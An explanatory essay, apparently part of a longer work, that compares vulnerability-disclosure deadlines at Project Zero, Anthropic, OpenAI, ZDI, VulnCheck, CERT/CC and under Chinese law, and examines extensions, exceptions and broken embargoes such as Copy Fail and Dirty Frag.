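Under 90+30, somebody had to decide whether and when the vendor had fixed the flaw, which was often difficult. Suppose the maker of the document viewer had turned off embedded fonts from its own server on day 12. Users would have been safe from Ines's attack, but the faulty code would still have been on their computers. The details would have come out on day 42 if this counted as a fix, or on day 92, 30 days after the patch, if it didn't.

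Supply chains cause a similar problem. A chipmaker might send phone makers a repaired driver on day 80, and the phones might receive it on day 150. If the chipmaker's delivery counts as the fix, publication falls 30 days later, on day 110. If the fix must reach phones to count, publication falls on day 90, because no user has a patch by then. Willis held that the bug is fixed for end users only when their phones receive the repair. For open-source projects, Project Zero treated a public source-code patch as usually equivalent to disclosure, even if users had no finished version to install yet.

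Silvanovich reports that it wasn't unusual for Project Zero and a vendor to exchange several messages about a single flaw before they agreed whether it was fixed. Code that vendors don't ship directly to users, and that outsiders can't inspect, was especially troublesome. She expects more disputes as vendors try remedies other than patches, such as temporarily disabling part of a program. Project Zero also now finds several flaws a week in products where it once found a few a year, so discussions that used to be tolerable have become a serious burden.

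Full X makes the discussion unnecessary, because either answer leads to the same publication date. Project Zero will still track whether vendors have fixed their flaws and tell them if they haven't. It can also describe how a mitigation protects users without making a judgment that has consequences for the vendor. The drawback is that a vendor that protected all its users on day 5 gets the same publication date as one that never opened the report.

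Under the earlier practice, if a vendor told Project Zero that it would not issue a patch, Project Zero also opened the report at once and labelled it "WontFix". It reasoned that a vendor who sees no security problem has little basis for asking for secrecy, and it found that the practice made vendors assess its reports more carefully. The exceptions that Silvanovich lists for Full X don't include refusals, so a flaw that a vendor refuses to patch would seem to stay secret until day X like any other, unless the vendor asks for publication.

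### Should serious flaws have shorter deadlines?

Three days after Project Zero's announcement, Anthropic published a policy that relies on the patch and the severity rating, both of which Project Zero had just rejected. For flaws reported from 1 January 2027, it gives vendors 30 days if the severity is high or critical and 45 days otherwise. The old limit was 90 days for both. Reports already open on 1 January keep their deadlines, so the vendor of a critical flaw reported on 31 December has until 31 March, while the vendor of one reported a day later has until 31 January.

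After a patch is available, Anthropic waits 30 days (down from 45) before sharing the full technical details. If a patch comes out on day 10, Anthropic publishes the full details on day 40, the same day as under 90+30. Anthropic and Project Zero agree that AI has made long embargoes less useful, but they disagree about the weeks after a patch. Anthropic's 30-day wait protects hardly anyone if practically every attacker can turn a patch into an exploit within hours, but it can still help if many attackers wait for someone else to explain the flaw.

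Silvanovich argues that a flaw's severity affects how much damage an attacker can do with it but not how likely an attacker is to find it. The model partly supports her. If one flaw is ten times as harmful as another, both h_s and h_p are ten times as large, so the comparison between secret days and public days stays the same, and so does the best deadline.

That result leaves out the cost of hurrying. In the earlier example, based on the work of Arora and colleagues, finishing a patch one day sooner cost the vendor $3,000 and saved users $10,000. For a milder flaw that costs users $1,000 a day, the same effort would cost $2,000 more than it saved. A planner who counts both the vendor's costs and the users' losses would therefore allow more time for the milder flaw, even if attackers were as likely to find it as the more serious one.

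The chances of discovery may differ as well. The exploit developers in the RAND study wanted flaws they could turn into working attacks, and other attackers presumably look for the same kind. If they concentrate on the places where serious flaws tend to be, λ is higher for those flaws. Silvanovich would then be wrong to conclude that severity has no bearing on the danger of waiting, though right that a severity rating doesn't make a flaw easier to find.

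Her argument is more convincing on administrative grounds. A policy with two deadlines needs someone to rate each flaw, and if a lower rating gives the vendor 15 more days, the vendor has a reason to argue for it. The finder then has to negotiate the rating on every report. With hundreds of reports, a deadline that nobody can dispute may be better even if it is slightly wrong, because agreeing on a well-chosen one can take a week.

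The disagreement has little effect on Project Zero's reports and matters mainly for the lesser flaws that Anthropic reports and Project Zero doesn't. Project Zero files only flaws it considers substantially severe. Most of those would probably fall under Anthropic's 30-day limit, and Project Zero will allow 30 days too from January 2028. Silvanovich accepts that vendors may reasonably leave some minor flaws unrepaired, such as a crash that nobody can exploit, but she doesn't think that decision should affect when the public learns about the flaw.

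### The 120-day deadlines

ZDI began in 2005 and at first let some vendors take years to patch. When it introduced a six-month limit, about 120 of the flaws it had reported were still unpatched, some after three years, according to CRN's *HP's Zero Day Initiative Gives Vendors Patching Deadline*. eWeek's *Software Flaw Disclosure Deadlines Raise Vendor-Researcher Tensions* reports that ZDI later cut the limit from 180 days to 120.

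ZDI's pages differ slightly on when the 120 days begin. Zero Day Initiative's *FAQs* count them from the first notification, while Zero Day Initiative's *Disclosure Policy* grants them once the vendor has responded. The difference is at most a few weeks, because ZDI doesn't wait long for an answer. It writes again after five business days, may turn to an intermediary after five more, and may publish an advisory 15 business days after its first attempt. A vendor that doesn't reply can therefore lose the embargo in three weeks, instead of getting about four months.

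ZDI publishes an advisory when the patch comes out, so a quick vendor shortens the embargo. If 120 days pass without a patch and the vendor has no reasonable explanation, ZDI publishes a limited advisory with a mitigation. This advisory reveals much less detail than the full report that Project Zero makes public, so it can embarrass the vendor at less risk to users, but it also gives defenders less information for checking whether the mitigation works.

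Severity does affect the Zero Day Initiative's (ZDI's) deadlines when a vendor has released a patch that doesn't work properly. ZDI allows 30 days for a critical flaw if attacks are under way or imminent, and 60 days for a critical or high-severity flaw if the patch gives some protection and no attack is imminent. Other flaws with faulty patches get 90 days. Shorter deadlines make sense here because attackers can use the failed patch to see where to look.

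The security company VulnCheck also allows 120 days, but on stricter terms. Its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, last revised in March 2026, treats any published patch as public disclosure, and VulnCheck publishes its own advisory on the same day as the vendor's patch or advisory. If a vendor releases a silent fix on day 40, VulnCheck won't wait until day 120 to publish. If the vendor has published nothing by day 120, VulnCheck publishes alone. If the vendor announces that it won't address the flaw, the timetable may no longer apply.

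Both organisations can protect their customers during the embargo. ZDI's parent company, TrendAI, sends its customers filters that block attacks on the flaw, with descriptions too vague to reveal what it is. VulnCheck may give customers details of the flaw so that they can defend themselves. A long embargo is therefore less dangerous for these customers than for everyone else. Neither organisation gives this as its reason for choosing 120 days, but it means their customers have less cause to complain about a slow vendor.

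### China's ban on publishing before a fix

All these finders reserve the right to publish a flaw before the vendor has taken measures to fix it, but Chinese law forbids this, as Duan and Xie (2021) explain in *Brief Review of Provisions on Administration of Security Vulnerabilities in Network Products*. A researcher who thinks earlier publication is necessary must assess the case jointly with the vendor and report it to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology and the Ministry of Public Security, which then take charge of publication. The industry ministry issued the rules with two other government bodies in July 2021. They took effect that September, and Digital Policy Alert's *Regulations on the Management of Network Product Security Vulnerabilities* still lists them as in force.

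Cary and Del Rosso (2023), in *Sleight of hand*, read the ban as Duan and Xie do, as lasting until a patch is available unless the vendor and the ministry agree otherwise. The Record's *Chinese government lays out new vulnerability disclosure rules* describes a softer rule, in which researchers must wait until the vendor has had a reasonable chance to release a patch. That would allow a deadline, since the reasonable time could run out before a patch exists. The stricter reading is probably right, because Duan and Xie are lawyers who went through the duties one by one.

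The rules also require researchers who publish a flaw to include a remedy or preventive measure, and forbid them to release tools made for attacks or exaggerate the danger. During major national events, they need the Ministry of Public Security's approval to publish at all. An organisation that refuses to correct a violation, or causes serious harm by it, faces a fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan and can lose its business licence.

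Without the threat of publication, pressure on vendors has to come from the state. A vendor must check a reported flaw immediately and repair it "in a timely manner", with no fixed number of days. If it refuses to correct a breach of its duties, or the breach has severe consequences, the fine is 50,000 to 500,000 yuan. That is a small sum for a large software company, and possibly less than a week of bad press would cost it. Some patches apparently take a long time or never arrive. Cary and Del Rosso found that one of China's public databases disclosed fewer flaws after the rules took effect, and stopped publishing on industrial control systems in 2022. They think its operators were probably waiting for patches.

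The vendor must also report the flaw to the industry ministry within two days. Cary and Del Rosso traced these reports from the ministry to other organisations, including a regional office of the Ministry of State Security, which conducts espionage. An organisation with an interest in attacking can therefore receive details of the flaw during the embargo, in addition to the usual risk that an attacker finds it independently. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, told The Record that a government's collection of unpatched flaws would also be a valuable target for foreign spies, and she worried that other countries would copy the requirement.

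The ban applies only to researchers in China. Mosk points out that researchers elsewhere can publish a flaw in a Chinese product without the vendor's cooperation, through an independent body that issues CVE identifiers. If Ines lived in Berlin and the document viewer came from Shanghai, she could still publish on 1 June, but if she lived in Shanghai, she would have to wait for the patch. Even if the vendor ignored her report, she couldn't take it to CERT/CC, because the rules forbid her to tell anyone abroad except the vendor about an unpublished flaw.

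### The rules side by side

The last column gives the date Ines's flaw would have become public, assuming a high severity rating, a report on 3 March, a patch on 4 May and no extensions.

| Policy | Clock starts | Limit | Effect of a patch in time | Published if there is no patch | Ines's flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CERT/CC, since 2000 | Report to CERT/CC | 45 days | None | Vulnerability Note, no exploit | 17 April |
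| Project Zero, 2014–2019 | Report to vendor | 90 days | Details at the patch | Full report | 4 May |
| Project Zero, 2020 | Report to vendor | 90 days | None | Full report | 1 June |
| Project Zero, 2021 to November 2026 | Report to vendor | 90 days | Details 30 days after the patch | Full report | 3 June |
| Project Zero, Full 90, then 60, then 30 | Report to vendor | 90, 60 or 30 days | None | Full report | 1 June, 2 May or 2 April |
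| Anthropic, from January 2027 | Report to vendor | 30 days, or 45 if less severe | Full details 30 days after the patch | The report | 2 April |
| Zero Day Initiative | First notice or vendor's reply | 120 days | Advisory with the patch | Limited advisory with mitigation | 4 May |
| VulnCheck | First contact with vendor | 120 days | Advisory the same day | Advisory | 4 May |
| China, since September 2021 | No clock | None | Publication becomes legal | Nothing, unless the ministries decide to publish | 4 May at the earliest |

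## Extensions, exceptions and flaws that cannot be fixed in time

Suppose a failed test had delayed the document viewer's patch from 4 May to 4 June, three days after Ines's deadline, and the vendor asked her to wait. The decision would be hers alone, because she set the deadline. If she agreed, users would avoid three days in which the flaw was public and had no patch, but the vendor would learn that she may extend her deadlines.

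### Who can grant more time

When a coordinator is involved, either the coordinator or the person who reported the flaw can end the embargo. According to CERT/CC's *An Overview of the Coordination Process*, CERT/CC has the final say over what appears on its own site, but the reporter may publish elsewhere at any time. An extension therefore lasts only as long as both of them want it to. It also has no effect on outsiders, and CERT/CC points out in *Disclosure Timing* that an attacker doesn't care that the vendor needs another month for testing.

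CERT/CC's 45-day limit has allowed exceptions from the start. CERT/CC (2000) announced that "extenuating circumstances" could make publication earlier or later, and gave as examples active exploitation, especially serious or trivial threats, and changes to an established standard. The wording hasn't changed since. In the current policy's FAQ, CERT/CC explains that serious or exploited threats will probably shorten the schedule, while changes to standards or to core parts of an operating system will lengthen it.

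*Disclosure Timing* seems to contradict this, because in it CERT/CC lists severe impact, especially on safety-critical systems and infrastructure, as a reason to delay disclosure. The model suggests why severity can favor either earlier or later disclosure. Greater severity raises the harm from both a secret flaw and a public one, so severity alone doesn't settle the date. A factory that can disconnect a vulnerable machine today gains much more from an early warning than a hospital that has to keep its infusion pumps running until the patch arrives.

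CERT/CC will also consider waiting if the vendor is still making progress in good faith, or if someone discovers late that other products depend on the faulty code. It sets no maximum delay, and tells vendors only that it allows "some negotiation on the timeline" and publishes after 45 days or on another agreed date.

### The 14-day grace period

Project Zero wanted a rule that was less open to argument. According to Threatpost's *Google Adds Grace Period to Disclosure Policy*, it had published a Microsoft flaw two days before the patch was due. Publishing then was unlikely to speed up a patch that Microsoft had already scheduled, so it put users at risk for almost no benefit. In February 2015, after what Willis calls helpful discussions with vendors, the team introduced a 14-day grace period. Google also moved any deadline that fell on a weekend or a US public holiday to the next working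 day.

MacRumors' *Google Relaxes Project Zero Bug Disclosure Policy* quotes the rule for getting extra time, which required a vendor to tell Project Zero before the deadline that it would release the patch on a specific day within 14 days after the deadline. If the vendor could not give such a date, Project Zero published on day 90. A promised date is better evidence than a progress report because everyone can see whether the vendor keeps it. Grooten (2015), in *Google relaxes disclosure policy following criticism*, thought the concession reasonable and saw little damage to Google's essential message that vendors must patch quickly.

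Under the later 90+30 rule, a grace period shortened the time users had to install the patch before Project Zero published the details. If a vendor released its patch on day 104, Project Zero still published on day 120, which left users 16 days instead of 30.

Between February 2015 and July 2025, vendors missed the 90-day deadline for 298 flaws and fixed 238 of those within the 14-day grace period. These counts fit two explanations. Most late vendors may have been only slightly late, in which case the grace period spared many users a needless risk. Vendors may also have learned to treat day 104 as the real deadline.

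The rule also took work to run, since about one report in eight needed an extension. People had to request and approve each one, then check that the patch arrived. Now that Project Zero reports so many more flaws, Silvanovich says such negotiations are "quickly becoming unmanageable", and the team dropped the grace period in November 2026.

As in 2015, a flaw can now be made public days before its scheduled patch. Vendors that release updates monthly will find this hardest to avoid once the limit falls to 30 days. If a vendor's next updates are due 3 and 33 days after the report, it has to finish the patch within three days, release it outside the usual schedule or leave users exposed for three days after the flaw is published.

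### Fixed limits and negotiated ones

VulnCheck's policy is blunter: "No deadline extensions will be given." However, VulnCheck reserves the right to deviate from its process. Refusing extensions is also easier with a 120-day limit, since a vendor that VulnCheck turns down has still had 16 days more than Project Zero allowed with its grace period included.

Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* sets a short limit but provides several ways to extend it. A vendor that is making progress may get 14 more days on request, without having to name a release date. Anthropic can also adjust a deadline because of events beyond its control or because a repair is exceptionally complex, and it sets no maximum for these cases.

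Anthropic expects to negotiate a timetable with the vendor when a flaw is in software that is hard to update, such as the software that runs critical infrastructure. It expects to do the same when a fix requires a change to a specification or an RFC, a document that defines how computers communicate over the internet. If the mistake is in the standard, every product that follows the standard correctly has the flaw. If one vendor repairs its product alone, that product may no longer be able to communicate with the others, so the vendors have to agree on a new standard before any of them can finish a patch.

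In *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger*, Garrity objected to an earlier version of Anthropic's policy because its many caveats made the real deadline hard to work out. He works for VulnCheck, which prefers simpler rules, but he also reported that nearly three weeks after Anthropic opened a public dashboard of its findings, ten flaws had passed the 90-day limit without publication and 168 more were due to reach it within a month. In November 2026 Anthropic acknowledged that it still had overdue high- and critical-severity flaws, and gave maintainers of the affected software another 30 days.

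Anthropic had good reason to hesitate. By 2 November it had reported 5,087 flaws in 680 open-source projects and knew of patches for only 629 of those flaws. Project Zero's argument that publishing unpatched flaws barely helps attackers was about a small number of flaws, and may not hold for hundreds at once. But maintainers who have seen one deadline pass without consequences have less reason to expect the next to be enforced.

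OpenAI doesn't promise a publication date, so vendors never have to ask it for an extension. Under its *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025), OpenAI usually publishes only with the vendor's explicit consent, but it may publish without consent if, for example, attackers are exploiting the flaw or the vendor hasn't acted diligently.

### Project Zero's five exceptions

Apart from grace periods, Project Zero has rarely given anyone extra time. Its FAQ, last updated in July 2025, lists ten exceptions among 2,103 flaws. The ten came from only five cases, because several of them were related.

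| Case | Flaws listed | Usual deadline | Days taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| task_t, in Apple's operating systems, 2016 | 1 | 90 days | 145 |
| Spectre and Meltdown, in processors | 1 entry, covering several flaws | 90 days | 216 |
| Windows flaw under attack, 2020 | 1 | 7 days | 23 |
| Flaws discovered under attack, October 2020 | 3 | 7 days | 98, 98 and 101 |
| Exynos phone modems, 2022–2023 | 4 | 90 days | 136 for three, 174 for one |

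The task_t flaw lay in the design of Apple's kernel, the core of its operating systems. The kernel keeps a record of each running program, and other parts of the system hold pointers to that record. When a program launched another with administrator rights, the kernel could reuse the same record, so an attacker with an old pointer gained control of the privileged program. These pointers were used throughout the system, and The Register's *How Google's Project Zero made Apple refactor its kernel* (2016) explains that Apple had no central point at which to cut off access.

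Apple learned of the flaw in early June 2016 and asked for 60 extra days, according to SC Magazine. The Register dates the report to February, but June fits the 145 days on Project Zero's list. Slashdot's *Google's 'Project Zero' Hid A Major Vulnerability in Apple's OS* relays an account in which Google first refused, then agreed to wait until 21 September, and extended the date again when Apple's September fix didn't work. Apple rewrote a large part of the code in October. Beer (2016), who had found the flaw, then published working exploits that defeated each of Apple's two earlier mitigations. Apple had received 55 extra days, close to the 60 it had requested.

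The reasons for the Exynos exception are clearer, because Project Zero announced it while the embargo was still running. It had reported eighteen flaws in Samsung Semiconductor modems, which connect phones to the mobile network. Four let an attacker who knew only a phone's number take over its modem, without the owner doing anything. Willis expected that skilled attackers could quickly build an exploit, and explained that Project Zero makes exceptions when publication would benefit attackers significantly more than defenders.

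The other fourteen flaws required a malicious network operator or access to the phone itself. That same day, Project Zero published four of these, which had already passed day 90.

Willis also told users that, until their phone's manufacturer released a patch, they could protect themselves from the worst flaws by turning off Wi-Fi calling and calls over 4G, if their carrier allowed it. The exception therefore delayed the technical details without delaying the warning. CERT/CC generally advises against hinting at a flaw, since a skilled person who knows which feature to examine can often find it. Naming those two settings gave attackers a clue, but unlike most hints, it also told users how to protect themselves.

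All five cases involved products from large companies, and the ones with a known history required repairs deep in a system or updates from several companies. None of the delays was indefinite. The two cases from 2020 are harder to explain because attackers were already using those flaws, so secrecy could only keep other attackers from using them too. Yet one of them had the longest extension relative to the usual limit, and the FAQ gives no reasons.

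Silvanovich writes that Project Zero will keep granting rare exceptions under Full X, but her announcement gives no criteria for them. In 2023 Willis stressed how quickly someone could build an exploit, but language models have made quick exploits so much more common that this criterion alone would now justify too many exceptions. The number of people at risk would be a more useful filter. It also matters whether a delay would help them. An update that will reach millions of phones in two months is a reason to wait, but waiting doesn't make a discontinued product safer, however many people use it.

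### When the vendor won't or can't patch

Under its old "WontFix" rule, Project Zero published a flaw immediately if the vendor declined to patch it or couldn't, and added its own assessment of the vendor's response. The rule was a fair reply to vendors that denied there was a security problem, but a vendor that admits the flaw is serious and can't update its devices has a very good reason to ask for secrecy.

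The rule seems to have lapsed with the move to Full X. Under Full 90, a vendor that refuses on day 5 to patch a flaw therefore gets 85 more days of secrecy than before, even though its users will still have no patch when the embargo ends.

Other finders treat refusal or silence as a reason to publish early, or at least not to extend the deadline. CERT/CC counts a vendor's denial as one reason for early release. If a maintainer doesn't answer within 15 days, Anthropic aims to take the report to an outside coordinator, and it publishes when the normal deadline expires.

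In the model, μ is zero for a product that nobody can patch, so no deadline can speed up the repair. Publication then helps only if users can protect themselves. Suppose an attacker already has the flaw, and publication would multiply attacks by five on users who remain exposed. Publication would then reduce total harm only if more than 80% of users acted on the warning. They may be more willing to act than usual, since knowing that no patch is coming gives them a reason to replace the product.

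Keeping an unpatched flaw secret also becomes more dangerous over time. If attackers rediscover 20% of such flaws each year, the chance that at least one attacker has found a given flaw reaches about two thirds after five years without a patch.

### Switching off the dangerous part

When a vendor says it can't fix a flaw in time, it often means it can't deliver a patch in time. Silvanovich explains that in an emergency, vendors usually confirm the flaw and write the patch quickly, and partner companies often waive their normal reviews. Most of the remaining delay comes from testing and delivery.

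A feature flag can shorten both testing and delivery. The vendor can test the program with a feature switched off long before anyone finds a flaw in it, and the instruction to switch it off is a tiny message that reaches users much faster than an update. In 2019, Apple stopped FaceTime callers from eavesdropping on people by switching off group calls before it had a patch. Some vendors can also switch off individual codecs, the components that compress and decode sound and video. If attackers start to exploit one, calls continue with another.

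Meta has built two versions of a video-calling library into one program, with a flag that selects the version in use, so it can go back to the old version if the new one causes problems. Silvanovich suggests that a vendor could instead include two different libraries that do the same job. If someone found a serious flaw in one, the vendor could switch to the other without removing the feature. This requires more testing, but the vendor can do that testing in advance.

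Before accepting that a flaw is unfixable, a finder should ask whether the vendor can stop attackers from reaching the faulty code. That depends largely on whether users can do without the part that contains it. People could do without group calls for a while, but no Apple device could run without the kernel records behind the task_t flaw, and Apple's attempts to protect them failed. The Exynos modems fell between these two cases, because a phone still works without Wi-Fi calling.

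Sometimes a vendor has no quick remedy because it never prepared one. It can't add a feature flag on day 89 to software that people have already installed. More time may protect its users this time, but it removes some of the pressure to prepare for the next flaw. Project Zero wants vendors, including hardware makers, to plan for the sudden publication of a serious flaw, because an attacker may find the next one first. A vendor that has planned well has a weaker claim to an extension, since publication does less harm once the vendor has turned off the dangerous feature.

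### Do exceptions favour powerful vendors?

Some people criticised Project Zero for not enforcing its deadline for Apple's task_t flaw. The SSL Store's *Apple Struggles to Fix Major Bug Found By Project Zero* quotes Project Zero's Ben Hawkes as saying that the flaw "could have been fixed under deadline". If he was right, Apple got 55 extra days because it was slow. The list of exceptions contains no small companies, and Google's own Pixel phones were among the devices with Exynos modems.

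The Exynos case is also good evidence against favouritism. Samsung had missed the deadline for both groups of flaws, but Project Zero withheld only the ones that put users in much greater danger. Pixel phones had patches for all four of the worst flaws in March 2023, so any further delay mainly protected people with other phones. Since February 2015, Project Zero has published 60 unpatched flaws and extended the 90-day deadline for only six. Large companies would probably dominate a list of flaws that threaten millions of people even if Project Zero treated every vendor alike. The FAQ doesn't list refused requests, so outsiders can't check whether Project Zero denied more time to smaller vendors with equally dangerous flaws.

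If exceptions depended on the number of people at risk, even an impartial finder's threat to publish would be weakest against the vendors whose delays endanger the most people. A company with a billion users could expect an exception for its most dangerous flaws because publication would harm so many people, while a small company could not.

A rule without exceptions would restore other vendors' belief in the deadline, but in March 2023 it would have required Project Zero to publish how to break into phones using only their phone numbers, while many owners were still waiting for an update. The risk to those owners outweighs the benefit. A better policy is to keep exceptions rare and publish each one with its reasons, as Project Zero did with the Exynos flaws. CERT/CC suggests asking a neutral third party for advice when people disagree about a date, which would be especially useful when the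 finder's employer sells one of the affected products.

Shorter deadlines will make it harder to keep exceptions rare. An Exynos patch that took 136 days was 46 days late under the 90-day limit but would be 106 days late under a 30-day limit. Vendors that once relied on the grace period will be able to get more time only through the exception clause. Project Zero will have to refuse nearly all their requests or return to the negotiations it dropped the grace period to avoid.

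## Why embargoes end early: attacks, leaks and rediscovery

An embargo protects users only while attackers don't know about the flaw. Once they do, secrecy mainly keeps the news from people who could protect themselves, no matter how much time is left before the deadline.

### When attackers already have the flaw

Suppose that on 10 March, a week after Ines's report, a bank discovers that someone broke into its network with a document that exploits the font-name flaw. Ines isn't due to publish for another 83 days. Until then, the intruder can keep using the flaw against people who don't know that opening a document is dangerous.

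Google, Anthropic and VulnCheck shorten the deadline to seven days when attackers are exploiting a flaw in the wild. Anthropic kept this limit in November 2026 when it shortened its other deadlines. Full X has no deadline of its own for such flaws, and Silvanovich refers those cases to Google's company-wide policy.

The model helps explain the hurry, because silence does harm only if an attacker knows about the flaw. If the chance of that was estimated at 5%, a confirmed attack makes the expected harm from each day of silence 20 times as high.

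Publishing at once would reveal the flaw to every other attacker, which is a good reason to wait a few days. Few vendors can test and deliver a patch in a week, but most can write instructions for switching off embedded fonts, and a warning is much more useful with such instructions.

The seven-day rule suits widespread attacks better than targeted ones. If criminals are already sending the document to every address they can find, publishing the flaw does little extra harm. But if a spy agency has used the document against forty journalists, publishing on day seven warns the journalists and also shows criminals how to attack ten million other people. If the criminals reach only one in a thousand of them, that is 10,000 new victims. This may be why Project Zero's few exceptions include flaws that were already under attack.

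### A secret shared among many

An embargo can also fail because someone who knows of the flaw reveals it, on purpose or by accident. If each of n organisations has a chance q of leaking during the embargo, and the leaks are independent, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − (1 − q)^n. If q is 1%, the chance is about 5% with five organisations and 26% with thirty. Doubling the length of the embargo at the same daily risk raises the chance with thirty organisations to 45%.

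Linux distributors have to manage this risk constantly. Organisations such as Ubuntu, Red Hat and SUSE each combine the Linux kernel with other software into an installable operating system, called a distribution. When the kernel's developers fix a flaw, each distributor has to adapt the fix to the versions its own users run, test it and ship it. A distributor that ships early reveals the flaw to people who want to attack the others' users, so they agree on a release date through linux-distros, a private mailing list run by the security project Openwall.

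Openwall's *Operating system distribution security contact lists* limits embargoes on the list to 14 days, and Openwall prefers fewer than seven. Members may use what they learn only to fix the flaw for their users, except for rare emergency changes to their own most essential systems. They may not even hint at the flaw to their customers. A member that leaks information must immediately tell the list and the finder, then investigate how the leak happened.

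*How long should security embargoes be?* (Edge, 2012) recounts that intruders compromised the list's predecessor, vendor-sec, in March 2011. That is partly why the limit is short. Anyone who can secretly read such a list gets a steady supply of unpatched flaws in widely used software. The current list encrypts its messages, but its server has to re-encrypt each one for every member, so someone who broke into the server could still read them.

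Alexander Peslyak, who runs the list under the name Solar Designer, gave more reasons for short embargoes in a 2012 thread, *distros & linux-distros embargo period and message format*, quoted in a reply by Deslauriers (2012) of Ubuntu's security team. With a short embargo, distributors that finish early don't have to hold their updates until the others are ready. There is less time for someone to rediscover the flaw, or for a member to publish it by mistake. Members also have fewer secrets to keep track of at once.

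None of this explains why the limit is 14 days rather than 10 or 20. In the same thread, Solar Designer (2012) guessed that embargoes on vendor-sec had lasted about 14 days on average, and wrote that "we turned the old average into the new maximum".

He wanted to go further and proposed 7 to 11 days. Deslauriers objected that distributors would keep a flaw to themselves until their own updates were nearly ready, and only then tell the others, who would have to rush. Kurt Seifried of Red Hat worried that distributions run by volunteers might not have enough people to finish in a week. The proposal failed, but the preference for less than seven days dates from that argument.

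Deslauriers had a point, because a limit on one list doesn't limit how long a flaw is kept secret elsewhere. The linux-distros list counts its 14 days from when a report arrives, whether or not a fix exists, while the kernel's security team counts up to seven days from when the fix is ready. *linux-distros list policy and Linux kernel, again* (Solar Designer, 2023) reports that after the two groups argued over a flaw in 2023, the kernel team changed its documentation to tell finders never to contact linux-distros before talking to the kernel team. Openwall now also tells finders of kernel flaws to wait for the fix before they write to the list.

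Processor flaws are the extreme case because they can stay secret for a year or more while chipmakers and operating system companies prepare. Solar Designer suggested telling the distributors about a week before publication, once the date was final. In July 2023 the distributors heard of one such flaw, Zenbleed, two days before the public did.

The 14-day limit therefore often covers only the last stage of an embargo. From January to October 2026, Openwall recorded 139 reports to its private lists, with a median embargo of 6.73 days. Some of those flaws may already have been secret for months.

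### Copy Fail

On 23 March 2026 the security company Theori reported a flaw to the Linux kernel security team, according to CyberScoop. The flaw, which Theori named Copy Fail, let anyone with an ordinary account on a Linux computer take full control of the machine, and it affected nearly every distribution since 2017. Theori (2026) said its AI tool, Xint Code, identified the flaw in one hour. That hour doesn't include the work of Taeyang Lee, the Theori researcher whose idea guided the tool's search.

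The flaw had been in the kernel for about nine years. An estimate of λ, the rediscovery rate, based on those years would have been very low, but the search took an hour with the right idea and a good model.

Theori published the details of Copy Fail and a working exploit on 29 April, 37 days after its report. CyberScoop says the major distributions had already issued patches, but the analyst wdormann wrote that none had an official update. His version is more likely, because Openwall's record of reports to its lists for March and April doesn't include Copy Fail. The kernel had a fix by then, but the distributors had apparently not received the usual private notice to prepare their own.

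The kernel team may not have been able to warn the distributors. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior kernel developer, wrote on 1 May that the team is not allowed to notify anyone "ahead of time" because it would then have to tell everyone, according to commenters who quoted his message in a forum discussion. If so, the finder has to tell the distributors, and a finder who doesn't know this may tell nobody.

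Within days, Iranian attackers were using Copy Fail to take over servers and flood other systems with traffic, according to The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes*. CISA added the flaw to its catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities. Telling more parties about a flaw makes a leak more likely, but in this case telling only a few probably left millions of machines without an update on the day the exploit came out.

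### Dirty Frag

Hyunwoo Kim, an independent researcher, did tell the distributors about Dirty Frag, two kernel flaws that together have much the same effect as Copy Fail. His embargo lasted just under four hours. Kim reported both flaws privately to the kernel's maintainers on 29 and 30 April, and also sent patches to the public mailing list for Linux networking, according to Help Net Security's *Dirty Frag*.

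On 7 May Kim gave the distributors the details and his exploit under a five-day embargo. According to his timeline, which john_strinlai quoted on a forum, Kim would publish too if someone else published the exploit during those five days.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 29–30 April | Kim reports both flaws to the kernel's maintainers |
| 5 May | A maintainer adds a fix for one flaw to a public code repository |
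| 7 May, 15:01 UTC | Kim informs the distributors, with publication planned for 12 May |
| 7 May | Someone outside the embargo publishes an exploit for one flaw |
| 7 May, 18:59 UTC | Kim publishes both flaws |
| Within 24 hours of publication | Microsoft confirms attacks |

No distribution had a patch ready when Kim published. Infosecurity Magazine's *Rushed Patches Follow Broken Embargo on New Linux Kernel Vulnerabilities* describes distributors hurrying to produce patches.

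Kim blamed an "unrelated third party", and The Record's *Dirty Frag Linux kernel hit by second major bug* reported that nobody knew who this was. The Decoder says third parties had independently discovered the same kind of flaw, based on an account by the security analyst Himanshu Anand. That would make Dirty Frag a case of rediscovery, but a message posted that same evening gives a different explanation.

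The message came from a developer who calls himself SiCk. He explains in *Copy Fail 2 / Dirty Frag* (SiCk, 2026) that he built his exploit, published on 7 May, by reading the code of the fix, which had been public since 5 May. Another developer, Brad Spengler, had already pointed out publicly that the fix was for the same kind of flaw as Copy Fail. SiCk writes that he had no contact with anyone on the distributors' list and didn't know about the 12 May date. Open Source For You's *Public Linux Code Commits Trigger Early Dirty Frag Disclosure* quotes him as saying, "I cannot break an embargo which I never entered into". He also apologised to Kim.

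His account fits the other evidence. The third party revealed only one of the two flaws, according to Help Net Security, and the fix SiCk read repaired only one. His account covers "at least one of the public artifacts", so someone else may also have published, but none of these sources gives evidence of a leak from the list.

The embargo's main weakness was that it began two days after the fix became public. Openwall normally treats a flaw as public once anyone can read the fix. It makes an exception for recent kernel fixes that don't look like security repairs, and Dirty Frag's embargo depended on that exception. The embargo could work only if no outsider recognised the fix as a security repair, and Spengler did. James (2026), a developer of the Gentoo distribution, thanked SiCk for the correction and added that the case shows how quickly people now turn fixes into exploits.

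Once SiCk's exploit was public, there was little reason to keep the first flaw secret. The case for publishing the second was weaker, because nobody had revealed it and it had no fix. Kim consulted the distributors' maintainers and published both at their request. Publication let the maintainers work in the open and tell users exactly what to switch off, but it also showed attackers a flaw they might not have known about.

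The fix of 5 May also introduced a new flaw that attackers could use against the kernel. Schaumann (2026) quotes Kim's estimate that the flaw existed for about nine days before the developers repaired it. The mistake shows why vendors want time to test, although nothing suggests that haste over the embargo caused it, since the fix came first.

### Evidence that people find the same flaws

Anand, who works at Cloudflare, offers better evidence of rediscovery than the Dirty Frag case does. In April 2026 he told an online shop about a flaw that let customers check out without paying. The shop replied that he was the eleventh person to report it in six weeks. According to The Decoder, Anand also quoted someone whose job is to sort such reports, who said that once one person finds a flaw with an AI tool, a wave of nearly identical reports arrives within days.

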